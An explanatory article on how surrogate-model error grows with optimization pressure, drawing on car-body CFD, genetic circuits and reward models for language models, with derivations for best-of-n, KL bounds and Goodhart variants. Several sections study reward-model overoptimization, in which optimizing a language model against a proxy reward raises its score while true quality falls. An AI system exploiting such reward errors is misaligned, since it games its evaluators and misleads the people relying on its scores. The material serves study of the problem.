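# How the gap between surrogate predictions and true performance grows with optimization pressure

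## What gap is measured, and what counts as optimization pressure?

A surrogate is a fast learned model that predicts the result of a slower evaluation. Engineers use surrogates in place of physics solvers, which can take hours or days to simulate one design. Developers of language models use them in place of human judges. In both fields, the slower evaluation defines true performance, and the surrogate estimates it. *Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Design Exploration on High Performance Computing Systems* (2026) describes a neural network, trained on 1,024 simulations of high-speed metal impacts, that makes a prediction in about 10 milliseconds, while the full simulation takes about 30 minutes. The network can make about 180,000 predictions in the time it takes to run one simulation, which makes it tempting to use the network to search for designs.

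*Programming with Neural Surrogates of Programs* (Renda, Ding and Carbin, 2021) describes surrogate optimization, in which programmers train a model to mimic a program, search for the inputs that do best on the model, and then use those inputs in the original program. The inputs can perform worse there than the model predicted, because a search that keeps inputs with high predicted scores will also keep inputs whose scores the model overestimates. To study how this gap grows with optimization pressure, researchers must measure both the gap and how hard the search optimizes, and they measure each in several ways that do not agree.

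### Two running cases

The first case is a car body. Computational fluid dynamics (CFD) computes a shape's drag by solving the equations of air flow around it. In *CANTO*, Leibovici, Kovachki and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on CFD results for a family of simplified car bodies with six adjustable dimensions. They then started from the lowest-drag acceptable car in the dataset and followed the network's gradients towards lower drag, while keeping the enclosed volume above a minimum and lift below a maximum. Finally, they ran CFD on the resulting shapes.

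The second case is a chatbot's answer. A reward model is a network that scores answers, trained on pairs in which someone has marked the better one. Developers can draw n answers and keep the one with the highest score (best-of-n sampling), or they can use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model repeatedly so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used both methods and tracked how the true score changed.

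### The gap and its sign

The gap is the surrogate's prediction for the selected design minus that design's true performance, with both signed so that higher is better. A positive gap means the surrogate overestimated the design's performance. For drag, where lower is better, both values change sign, so the gap is true drag minus predicted drag.

For one of the optimized bodies, Leibovici and colleagues report a predicted drag coefficient of 0.1566 and a CFD value of 0.1586. The surrogate underestimated drag by 0.0020, a gap of 1.3% of the CFD value. The new design's CFD drag was still 15% lower than that of the best comparable car in the dataset, which had a drag coefficient of 0.1867.

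Engineering papers often report the size of the gap but not its sign. *Knowledge-Constrained Shape Optimization with a Mixture-of-Experts Neural Operator for High-Confidence Design* (Fan, Bin and colleagues, 2026) divides the absolute difference between predicted and simulated drag by the simulated drag. It accepts a design that needed a solver check if the result is at most 2.5% and the solver confirms an improvement. This is a sensible acceptance rule, but a 2% discrepancy doesn't show whether the surrogate overestimated or underestimated performance, and only an overestimate is a positive gap.

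The predicted and true values must also measure the same quantity. In *Flow-Corrected Shape Optimization* (2026), the search stopped when the surrogate predicted a 30% cut in drag, but CFD then showed a cut of 17.35%. The surrogate predicts only the drag caused by air pressure, while the CFD figure also includes skin friction. An unknown part of the gap of nearly 13 percentage points therefore comes from the difference in definitions, and predicting pressure drag more accurately would not remove it.

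### Gap, fall and shortfall

Two other quantities often travel under the same name as the gap. One is the fall in true performance once a search has gone too far. The amount of optimization pressure at which true performance peaks, and beyond which it drops while the surrogate's score still rises, is the turning point; overoptimization is optimization past it. The other is the shortfall, which is the true performance of the best design available minus the true performance of the design that the search selected. (The vocabulary is a trap here: Gao and colleagues use "shortfall" for the difference between predicted and actual reward, which is the gap.)

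An invented search shows how the three come apart. Suppose the best design in the whole space has a true score of 70.

| Search step | Predicted score | True score | Gap | Fall from the search's own best | Shortfall from 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 51 | 1 | 0 | 19 |
| 2 | 58 | 55 | 3 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 65 | 59 | 6 | 0 | 11 |
| 4 | 72 | 61 | 11 | 0 | 9 |
| 5 | 80 | 58 | 22 | 3 | 12 |

The gap grows at every step, but true performance improves until step 4, the turning point, and the shortfall shrinks until then too. An engineer who stopped at step 2 because the gap had tripled since step 1 would give up six points of true performance. The gap widens whenever predicted performance rises faster than true performance, even if both are rising, so a widening gap does not prove overoptimization. A design can also be mediocre when the gap is small, as at step 1, where the surrogate's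 prediction is nearly right.

The shortfall is the hardest of these to measure because it requires knowing the best design. In *Fidelity Regret*, Flynn (2026) enumerated every option to find it. The study scored 21,362 genetic circuits, which are logic circuits that biologists build from genes inside living cells, using a simple simulator and more detailed reference models. The simulator is a simplified set of equations, not a learned model, but the same definition of shortfall applies. Flynn scales the shortfall so that 0 is the best design under the reference model and 1 is the worst. It averaged 0.369 over 72 combinations of parts library, circuit and reference model, and was zero in only six.

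When the reference predicted the burden that a circuit places on the cell's growth, the surrogate simulator's top-ranked design had a median percentile of 0.549 under the reference, compared with 0.5 for a design picked at random. The gap in the strict sense is undefined here because the surrogate predicts the circuit's signal levels, which can't be meaningfully subtracted from growth burden. The shortfall can still be calculated because it compares only true scores.

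Flynn also ran a control showing that more pressure does not always increase the shortfall. Language models proposed circuits, the surrogate simulator chose among them, and Flynn scored the same choices against two references. Against growth burden, the shortfall rose from 0.558 to 0.674 as pressure increased. Against a measure of how well the circuit separates its on and off signals, it fell from 0.313 to 0.199. On that second measure, the surrogate's top-ranked design is in fact the best one.

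Most design spaces are too large to enumerate, so *Physics-Informed Uncertainty Enables Reliable AI-driven Design* (2026) instead runs the same search with the solver scoring every candidate and uses the result as an upper bound on performance. The study sought structures with a chosen transmission profile. The surrogate-only search did much worse than the bound when the profile blocked a band of frequencies, but roughly matched it when the profile passed a band.

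### Measures of optimization pressure

Optimization pressure is how strongly a search selects on the surrogate. The simplest measure is the number of search steps. It is easy to record but means little outside the run that produced it, because one optimizer may change a design far more per step than another. Even within one method, the distance moved need not be proportional to the number of steps. In the reinforcement learning runs of Gao and colleagues, the KL divergence from the starting model (explained below) grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

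The number of candidates is better defined, provided they are independent draws from one source. A thousand near-copies of one car offer hardly more choice than a single car. The count also doesn't reflect the quality of the source, which determines how far its best members can stray.

Engineers often prefer to measure distance from the training data. The simplest measure is the distance from the selected design to its nearest training example, but the result depends on how distance between two shapes is defined. Fan and colleagues compare the features that their surrogate's encoder extracts from each design. For a new car, they combine Euclidean distance, nearest-neighbour distance and cosine similarity, and call the car familiar if two of the three agree. During the search, they switch to the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a design lies from the centre of the training data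 relative to the data's spread. They send a candidate to the solver if more than 60% of the training designs are at least as close to the centre as the candidate is.

Measuring distance from the centre makes an empty patch in the middle of the data look safe, which a nearest-neighbour distance would not. It also misses any detail of the shape that the encoder leaves out, and a surrogate is likely to be wrong about such details. A more basic limit is that distance shows where a design lies, not how strongly a search selected it. A design drawn at random from far outside the data is out-of-distribution without any selection, while a search can select strongly among designs that all lie close to the data.

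For language models the usual measure is KL divergence. Take outputs from the optimized model, ask for each one how much more probable it is under the optimized model than under the initial one, and average the logarithm of that ratio. The result is zero when the two models are identical, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. For best-of-n there is a formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

If no two outputs have the same score, the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the initial model is log n − (n − 1)/n. To derive this, we can replace each output's score with its percentile u among the initial model's outputs, so that a single draw is uniform between 0 and 1. The highest of n draws then has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under that density, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u, and the average of log u is −1/n.

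| n | KL (nats) | Expected percentile of the winner's score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 90.9 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 99.90 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 99.998 |

KL rises with the logarithm of n, so going from 1,000 candidates to 60,000 adds only about 4 nats.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound, though the literature had treated it as exact for years. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. At most, sampling can produce the good output every time, which is a divergence of log 2, or about 0.69 nats, yet the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close when repeated outputs are rare; a sufficient condition is that n² times the probability of the most likely output is far below 1. Long free-form answers come much nearer to meeting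 this condition than yes-or-no replies do. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the same expression as a bound, along with bounds for other measures of divergence.

A more serious problem than ties is that KL is a poor way to compare optimization methods, though Gao and colleagues found that it orders the results of a single method well. In their experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to raise the true score and to lower it. Gao and colleagues point out that a model can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which raises KL without affecting the score, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal with very little KL. When they plotted the true score against the surrogate's score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. KL also requires two probability distributions, so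 it can't be applied to a gradient search that moves one car body from one starting shape.

The percentile of the selected design's surrogate score among randomly drawn designs is one measure of optimization pressure that applies to both cars and chatbots. For best-of-n without ties, its expected value is n/(n + 1), as the table shows, and Beirami and colleagues prove that the corresponding win rate against a single random draw can never exceed that figure. A gradient search whose result outscores 999 of every 1,000 random designs has therefore applied about as much pressure as best-of-1,000. The percentile depends on where the random designs come from, so papers have to state their source. Once a search beats every random design in the largest sample that is practical to draw, the percentile is 100 and cannot register further pressure. Flynn reports a different percentile, which ranks the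 selected design by its true score and so describes the outcome of the search.

### Why held-out error is not the gap

Surrogates usually come with a test score. The developers set aside some examples, train on the rest, and report the average error on the part they set aside. This held-out error answers a fair question about designs that resemble the training data and that nobody chose for their scores. The gap concerns a design that the search did choose, and the search chose it because the surrogate's prediction was high. If a surrogate is accurate on 9,990 designs out of 10,000 and wildly optimistic about the other ten, its average error looks excellent, and the search returns one of the ten. (How fast this effect should grow with the number of candidates is a matter of probability theory, and the next section works it out.)

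Abubakar, Assabil and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Gated Surrogate-Assisted Stochastic Optimization*, ran something close to a controlled test. They trained two networks with the same architecture and budget on the same simulations of solar power in an electricity grid, but gave one, the physics-informed network, extra penalties for violating physical relations. The normalized test errors were 0.351 and 0.353. Each network then guided its own search, and the resulting designs were checked in the simulator. The plain network agreed with the simulator on whether a design was acceptable for 44.4% of its 72 designs, and the physics-informed network for 93.4% of its 183. Every disagreement was a false rejection, a design predicted to be unacceptable but found acceptable in simulation, so the result is not an example of a positive gap. It does show that two surrogates with nearly the same held-out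 error can behave very differently on the designs their searches reach.

Flynn saw a similar drop when training models to predict the difference between the fast simulator and a cytometry-based reference. On random test splits, the models explained between 52% and 97% of the variance. When the test set was skewed towards designs that an optimizer tends to select, the figure ranged from 70% down to well below zero, which is worse than guessing the average every time. For airfoils, *ShapeBench* (2026) cites average drag errors as low as 0.37% in ordinary flow for a neural surrogate, but finds an error of about 9% at the best design from a search for high lift-to-drag ratio. This contrast slightly overstates the effect of optimization, because dividing lift by a small drag amplifies any error in the drag. On a different airfoil task in the same benchmark, the error at the best designs never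 exceeded 2.67%.

Optimization does not always select a design with a large surrogate error. The car surrogate of Leibovici and colleagues stayed within 2.2% of CFD on all its optimized shapes, in a search confined to the range of dimensions that the dataset covers. In contrast, *HFORD* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes searches for on-chip inductors in which the surrogate predicts that a design almost exactly meets the target, but the electromagnetic solver shows that it misses by a wide margin. This "optimization illusion", as the paper calls it, occurs even though the surrogate has good held-out accuracy. Only a true evaluation of the selected design can distinguish the two cases.

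### Two ways to obtain the truth

In engineering, the true evaluation is usually re-simulation, which means running the high-fidelity solver on a design found with the surrogate. This works best with the same solver settings that produced the training data, which Leibovici and colleagues used, because different settings can change the measured gap. Most checks cover only finished designs, so they measure the gap at the end of optimization but not how it developed. *Aerodynamic Shape Design Space Exploration with Deep Latent Diffusion Model* (2026) is more useful because it compares predicted and simulated lift-to-drag ratios along the whole optimization path.

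A solver is also an approximation, because it divides space into a mesh of small cells and its answer depends on their size. In the car study by Fan and colleagues, drag computed on the mesh used for all the training data differed by 0.29% from drag computed on a finer mesh, which is too little to matter. In *Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design* (2026), a study of power electronics, the computed stress in a ceramic layer changed by −15.9% to +15.1% with the mesh for some designs. A 10% gap in that stress might therefore be due entirely to the mesh rather than the surrogate.

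For reward models, the equivalent of a solver run would be a panel of people judging every selected answer, and few laboratories could pay for that at each point of a curve. Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a gold reward model, a fixed network of 6 billion parameters whose scores they treated as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on at most 90% of those labels. They then optimized against the proxies and used the gold model to measure the true score as often as they wanted. This is why the reward-model literature has full curves with fitted equations, while the engineering literature mostly has scattered endpoints.

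A drag coefficient has a fixed physical meaning, but a reward score has no natural zero or unit, which makes the gap harder to interpret. Gao and colleagues had to shift every model's scores so that the initial language model averaged zero, and rescale them, before they could meaningfully subtract gold scores from proxy scores. The size of the gap therefore depends partly on that calibration. They also acknowledge that their setup, which uses a gold model in place of people, leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people actually want. Re-simulation similarly leaves out any mismatch between the solver's results and performance on the road.

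## Why does choosing by an imperfect surrogate create a gap, and how fast should it grow?

A surrogate can be right on average about every design and still overestimate the one a search picks. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed this for decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. In the paper's simplest example, three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 1. Although each estimate is unbiased, the highest of the three averages 0.85, and the chosen option is worth zero. Smith and Winkler call this average gap of 0.85 the expected disappointment.

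More options make it worse, at a diminishing rate. The table that Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reprints from Smith and Winkler gives 1.03 for four options and 1.54 for ten. Ben-Haim also sets out a short proof that needs no normal distribution. Call the design with the highest estimate "chosen" and the design with the highest true value "best". Then:

estimate of chosen − truth of chosen
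≥ estimate of chosen − truth of best
≥ estimate of best − truth of best

The first inequality holds because no design has a higher true value than the best one, and the second because no design has a higher estimate than the chosen one. The last line averages zero because the estimates are unbiased. So the average gap is at least zero, and it is positive if errors sometimes lead the search to choose a design that isn't the best.

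The expected disappointment is largest when the options have equal true values, because then the errors alone decide the choice. It shrinks when the true values differ, though less than *The Optimizer's Curse* first reported. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, traced the original figures to a mistake in their simulation. For true values of −1, 0 and 1, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22. For true values of −2, 0 and 2, the decision maker picks the best option 92% of the time and still overestimates it by 0.21 on average.

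The gap is smaller when options share errors. Smith and Winkler consider two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the decision maker picks an overestimated option. If the errors always match, the choice makes no difference and the average gap is zero. Surrogates tend to make similar errors on similar designs, so near-copies of one design add little to the gap.

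The curse applies to choosing a surrogate as well as to choosing a design. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) considers several models scored on the same validation set. Even if all the models are equally good, the top score exceeds their common average, and the paper splits that excess exactly into one premium per observation.

### The Gaussian case

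To get a growth rate, we need a model of the errors. The simplest is

S = T + E

where S is the surrogate's score, T is the truth, and E is an error independent of T. Both T and E are normally distributed across designs, and we measure scores from the average design, so that S, T and E all have mean zero.

Suppose a design scores s on the surrogate. How much of that score is error? The best straight-line prediction of E from S has slope Cov(E, S)/Var(S). Because E is independent of T, Cov(E, S) is just Var(E). For normal variables this line gives the exact conditional average, so the error accounts for a fraction Var(E)/Var(S) of the score. Now draw n designs and keep the one with the highest S. Its expected score is SD(S) × m(n), where SD is the standard deviation and m(n) is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. Multiplying the two gives

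gap = Var(E)/SD(S) × m(n)

For a truth with standard deviation 1 and an error with standard deviation 0.5, Var(S) is 1.25, SD(S) is 1.118, and the formula gives these values:

| Candidates n | m(n) | Predicted score | True score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.72 | 1.38 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 0.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.44 | 4.35 | 1.09 |

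The gap is 20% of the predicted gain in every row. It grows very slowly with the number of candidates, so doubling the gap at 1,000 candidates would take roughly ten billion candidates.

The slow growth comes from the thin tails of the normal distribution. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), which studies how training data limits true gains, shows this with a standard argument. Let Z be the highest of n standard normal draws. For any positive t, e^(tZ) is at most the sum of e^(tz) over all n draws z, and that sum averages n × e^(t²/2). Taking logarithms gives an upper bound of (log n)/t + t/2 on the average of Z. The bound reaches its smallest value, √(2 log n), at t = √(2 log n). At n = 1,000 this is 3.72, somewhat above the exact average of 3.24, and the ratio of the bound to the exact average approaches 1 as n increases.

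Aouad and colleagues also prove a bound for any optimization method. If a policy stays within K nats of KL divergence from the initial one, and rewards are normal under the initial policy, then its expected true reward can rise by at most √(2K) standard deviations. The same proof applies to the error, so the average gap can't exceed SD(E) × √(2K) if the errors are normal under the initial policy, even if they depend on the truth. In the example, best-of-1,000 uses 5.9 nats, which allows a gap of up to 1.72. The actual gap is 0.72, because selection raises the true value more than the error.

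In the formula, the gap is also proportional to the variance of the surrogate's error when that error is small, so halving the error's standard deviation to 0.25 cuts the gap at 1,000 candidates from 0.72 to 0.20.

In this model, the expected true performance is a fixed fraction of the surrogate's score, here 80%, so designs with higher scores are always better on average. Gao and colleagues derive the same relation for reward models and show that it holds approximately when the error is confined to a narrow range instead of being normally distributed. True scores in their experiments did eventually fall, so they conclude that something outside this model must have caused the decline.

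Smith and Winkler recommend a well-known correction for this kind of gap, which is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation by Bayes' rule. They call this disciplined skepticism. In the example, it multiplies every predicted gain by 0.8, and the average gap disappears. The ranking of the designs stays the same, so the search returns the same design with a more realistic forecast. Ben-Haim objects that the correction requires the distributions of truth and error, and that it isn't clear where an analyst would get them.

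### Errors with heavier tails than the truth

We now suppose that the surrogate in the Gaussian example greatly overestimates a few designs, the flaw described in section 1. It adds 10 points to the score of one design in 1,000, chosen at random.

| Candidates n | True score, normal errors | Gap, normal errors | True score, with the flaw | Gap, with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.38 | 0.34 | 1.36 | 0.44 |
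| 100 | 2.24 | 0.56 | 2.03 | 1.46 |
| 1,000 | 2.90 | 0.72 | 1.22 | 6.63 |

The average absolute error across all designs rises only from 0.40 to 0.41, a change that would barely show up in a held-out test. But the gap at 1,000 candidates becomes nine times as large, and the true score now rises and then falls as the number of candidates grows. A search of 100 candidates usually includes no flawed design, while a search of 1,000 includes at least one 63% of the time and selects it, although its true quality is close to average.

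This example has an artificial ceiling because every flawed design gets the same bonus. At 10,000 candidates, nearly every search finds several flawed designs and picks the best of them, so the true score rises back to about 1.35. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens without a ceiling. It calls a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential in x, as it does for a power law. Its model of optimization keeps every output whose surrogate score exceeds a threshold, then raises the threshold.

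If the error is independent of the truth and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average truth of the surviving outputs falls back to the average of unselected outputs as the selection threshold rises. The proof needs a slightly stronger condition than heavy tails, and a truth whose tail is lighter by more than a factor of the threshold. If instead the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and the truth has no upper limit, the average truth rises without limit. The difference shows at a very high score, such as 50. If truth and error are both normal, a score of 50 most likely comes from both being large. If the error is heavy-tailed, it most likely comes from an error of about 50 and an ordinary truth, so the score carries almost no information about the truth.

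*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches a matching result using correlations. Normally distributed errors weaken the correlation between the measure and the goal only slightly. If the errors have a thicker power-law tail than the goal, the correlation becomes negative among the designs with the highest scores.

Heavy tails also remove the limit that KL divergence placed on the gap in the Gaussian case. Kwa and colleagues prove that if scores are heavy-tailed under the initial policy, another policy can have an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from it. Their construction raises the probability of scoring above t to c/t, where c is a constant. Each of those outputs scores more than t, so this adds at least about c to the average score. The resulting KL divergence is about (c/t) × log(1/p) nats, where p is the original probability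 of scoring above t. For a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t increases.

If a surrogate's error is independent of true performance, selecting by the surrogate is no worse on average than choosing at random, however heavy the error's tail, because a design with higher true performance is always at least as likely to pass the selection threshold. If a search ends with true performance below that of a random initial design, either its errors depend on true performance or it has moved away from the designs it started with.

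Kwa and colleagues tested whether real errors are heavy-tailed by examining the scores of two small open reward models, since heavy-tailed errors would normally make the scores heavy-tailed too. On 16,000 answers from a 7-billion-parameter chat model, the scores looked roughly normal. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, one model's scores again looked normal and the other's were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores, but the best one they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would take 13.35 nats and raise the average score by only 0.026. This is decent evidence against common large errors. It can't exclude rare ones, because 16,000 answers would most likely miss a flaw that affects one answer in 100,000, and the search couldn't cover every possible sequence.

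If the tails are light, Kwa and colleagues' own theorem predicts that true performance should keep rising, yet Gao and colleagues saw it fall. Kwa and colleagues think the likeliest explanation is that errors depend on the truth. They show with a small counterexample how little dependence it takes. Let the truth be standard normal. When it lies between −1 and 1, the surrogate adds a normal error with standard deviation 2, and otherwise the surrogate is exact. The errors are unbiased at every level of truth and have light tails. But only mediocre designs ever receive a lucky error, so they crowd out the good ones among the highest scores. Working the example through, the average truth of the survivors is 0.74 at a threshold of 1 and 0.32 at a threshold of 4. (Kwa and colleagues put the eventual limit at 0. It is actually 1, because a slightly better mediocre design still has an edge at very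 high thresholds, but their point that the climb stops is correct.)

### Leaving the region where the surrogate learned

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, classify the ways optimizing a measure breaks its relation to the goal. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) Two of their categories arise from selection alone. In the regressional case, the measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for the measure also selects for the noise. The Gaussian model above is an example of this effect, which Manheim and Garrabrant regard as unavoidable for any inexact measure. In the extremal case, selection pushes designs into a region where the relation between measure and goal no longer holds.

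They describe two routes to the extremal case. One is model insufficiency: the true relation is the same everywhere, but the learned approximation fits it only near the data. Suppose the true performance of a design with a single dimension x is

T = x − 0.1x²

and the training data covers x from 0 to 1. A straight line, S = 0.9x, agrees with the truth exactly at both ends of that range and is never off by more than 0.025 in between. Then a search increases x:

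| x | Predicted | True | Gap | Gap as share of predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 22% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 44% |
| 7 | 6.3 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 67% |
| 10 | 9.0 | 0 | 9.0 | 100% |

True performance peaks at x = 5, and the gap grows roughly with the square of the distance. This example has no noise, so averaging many surrogates of the same kind would not help. The example also suggests a way to tell the mechanisms apart in measured curves. With independent normal errors, the gap is a constant share of the predicted gain, while here the share keeps rising. A rising share alone doesn't identify the extremal case, since rare large errors also produce one, but a constant share would be a good reason to doubt that the search had reached an unusual region.

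The other route is a change in regime, where different processes govern different regions. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is wind speed, whose relation to height changes above the atmospheric boundary layer. Similarly, an aircraft wing's lift rises almost linearly with its angle to the air until the flow separates, the wing stalls and lift drops. A surrogate fitted only to angles below the stall could be nearly perfect there and contain no information about the drop.

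*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the regressional case to interpolation and the extremal case to extrapolation, and argues that the extremal case is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as optimization gets stronger. The Bayesian correction for the regressional case requires only the size of the noise, but for the extremal case an engineer would need to know how true performance behaves where there are no data. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise says that strong optimization moves language models' outputs into regions that the evaluator's training data barely covers. Gao and colleagues also expect the extremal case to explain most of the fall they measured. In their example, a reward model trained on data where longer answers are always better can learn that length is good without limit.

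Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider the case of unlimited search, in which an agent fully understands its environment and chooses whatever policy maximizes a proxy reward. They compare two baselines. The first is the value of acting with no information about the environment or the true reward, which is useless but harmless, as when a robot with random controls falls over. The second is the value of competently maximizing a reward function unrelated to the true one, as when a very capable robot with a random goal rearranges the world around it. In their examples, the second baseline is far lower.

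Their first theorem gives the minimum information that the proxy must carry about the true reward if the agent is to stay above a safety threshold between these baselines:

bits needed ≥ (1/p) × D

Here p is the probability, averaged over environments, that a capable agent could bring about the single most attainable outcome. D is a KL divergence that grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer. The factor 1/p appears because a known good outcome may turn out to be unreachable, so the proxy has to rank enough alternatives. For example, if the threshold is 0.5, the baseline is 0.001 (including the theorem's small allowance for variance) and p is one in a million, then D is about 4 bits and the proxy needs about 4 million bits. The 90,000 comparisons used by Gao and colleagues contain at most 90,000 bits of labels.

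These numbers are invented, and the result is sensitive to them. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying a single outcome could take terabytes and that there could be millions or billions of outcomes, in which case no dataset would be nearly large enough for safety. The result depends mostly on the assumption that rewards are independent across outcomes, so that learning about one reveals nothing about the others. Surrogates exist because this is false for problems like car design, where two nearly identical cars have nearly identical drag. A second theorem lets outcomes within a group share a reward, but the groups remain independent. The bound therefore describes a search that reaches outcomes about which the data are uninformative, and it is probably not very relevant to a search over six dimensions of a car body.

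Marklund and colleagues also prove that limited pressure can help. They penalize the agent's KL divergence from a harmless baseline, which chooses uniformly among the best uninformed policies. Some proxy and some positive amount of pressure beat this baseline, however few bits the designer can provide, as long as those policies are not all equally good in the real environment. They call this result Goldilocks' Law. Together with the first theorem, it implies that there is a turning point, but not where it is or what shape the curve has on either side.

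### Following the surrogate's gradient

Best-of-n only picks among designs that already exist. A gradient search builds new ones, and it does so by moving in whatever direction the surrogate rates most highly. To see what this does to the gap, write the surrogate as S(x) = T(x) + E(x) again, where x is now a list of design variables. A step of size s takes the design from x to x + s∇S, and ∇S is ∇T + ∇E. For a small step, any smooth quantity changes by its own gradient dotted with the movement, so

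change in gap ≈ s × (|∇E|² + ∇E·∇T)

change in truth ≈ s × (|∇T|² + ∇E·∇T)

Neither formula contains the value of E, so the surrogate can be exactly right at the starting design and the gap will still open on the first step if the error has a slope there. If the gradients of the truth and the error are perpendicular, the gap grows by s|∇E|² at every step, and it grows in proportion to the number of steps as long as the slopes stay the same size. With a truth gradient of length 1, a perpendicular error gradient of length 0.5 and steps of 0.1, each step adds 0.125 to the prediction, 0.1 to the truth and 0.025 to the gap, so the gap is again 20% of the predicted gain.

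True performance falls when the error's gradient opposes the true performance gradient and is larger. For example, suppose the true performance gradient has length 1 and the error gradient has length 1.5 in exactly the opposite direction. A step of s times the prediction's gradient then lowers true performance by 0.5s while raising the prediction by 0.25s.

A low held-out error doesn't guarantee a small slope. For example, a surrogate with 1,000 design variables might have an error that is the sum of small ripples, 0.01 × sin(100x) for each variable x. The typical error over random designs is about 0.22, less than half of the 0.5 in the earlier example. But a gradient search can climb all the ripples at once if the truth doesn't slope too steeply against them. Where all the ripples peak together, the error is 10, or about 45 typical errors. Random sampling would essentially never find that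 point, since even the largest of a million normal errors is only about 5 standard deviations from the mean. A formula for best-of-n can therefore badly underestimate the gap from a gradient search on the same surrogate.

Optimization by changing probabilities, as in reinforcement learning, follows the same pattern, with variances in place of squared slopes. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) uses the standard target policy for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which multiplies each output's initial probability by e^(S/λ) and rescales. A smaller λ means more pressure. Differentiating with respect to 1/λ gives a growth rate of Var(E) + Cov(E, T) for the gap and Var(T) + Cov(E, T) for the truth. These variances and covariances are over the current policy's outputs, not the training examples. In the paper's two-output example, optimization lowers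 the true acceptance rate even though the reward looked predictive in training.

This also reconciles growth rates that look different at first. With independent normal errors, the gap equals Var(E)/λ, and the KL divergence is Var(S)/(2λ²). Eliminating λ gives

gap = Var(E)/SD(S) × √(2 KL)

For best-of-n, KL is close to log n when n is large, so this is the same growth as √(2 log n). In the reinforcement learning runs of Gao and colleagues, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, which would make the gap proportional to steps, as in the gradient derivation. A straight line against steps, a square root against KL and a near-flat curve against candidates can all describe the same underlying growth. (The curves that Gao and colleagues actually fitted to true scores include an extra term for the fall.)

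### Which assumptions fail in real searches

The assumption of independent error is the least realistic, and its failure can shrink the gap as well as widen it. A network that minimizes squared error on plentiful data learns to predict the average true performance of designs it cannot distinguish. Its predictions therefore vary less than true performance does, and it underrates the best designs and overrates the worst. In the formula, Cov(E, T) then equals −Var(E), so the gap's growth rate is zero, and best-of-n sampling from the training distribution would produce no average gap for any n. Real networks have finite data and fall short of this ideal, but it may explain why some surrogates remain accurate when a search stays within the range of the training data. Plugging a held-out error into the Gaussian formula may therefore overstate the gap in that range.

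Outside that range, the covariance need not stay at this convenient value. The fixed source of designs is therefore an equally fragile assumption. Best-of-n from one source satisfies it by construction, but an evolutionary search doesn't, because it makes new candidates by varying earlier winners, which have already benefited from the surrogate's errors. These candidates are also close relatives with similar errors, so using the total number of evaluations as n overstates the number of independent draws. The first effect makes the Gaussian formula's estimate of the gap too low and the second makes it too high, and which effect is larger can't be determined from the formula.

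The gradient formula assumes small steps and nearly constant gradients. But gradients change as the design moves, and a search that settles at a peak of the surrogate takes ever smaller steps, so the gap can grow in proportion to the number of steps for only part of the run. At that peak the surrogate's gradient is zero, so the gradients of the true performance and the error cancel. Unless both are zero, true performance would still improve in some direction along which the surrogate is flat.

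Most engineering searches also have constraints, such as the limit on lift in the car example, and the surrogate often predicts those too. Selection then acts on errors in both the constraints and the objective, so the search can select some designs that are predicted to satisfy a limit but actually violate it. A gap measured in drag alone would not include these violations.

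## What happens to the gap as a design search runs longer?

The gap could grow steadily, flatten out or jump suddenly, depending on the surrogate's errors. To find out which happens, engineers have to run the true evaluation on designs from throughout a search. This takes a lot of computation, and an engineer designing a car has little reason to simulate the worse designs that came before the final one.

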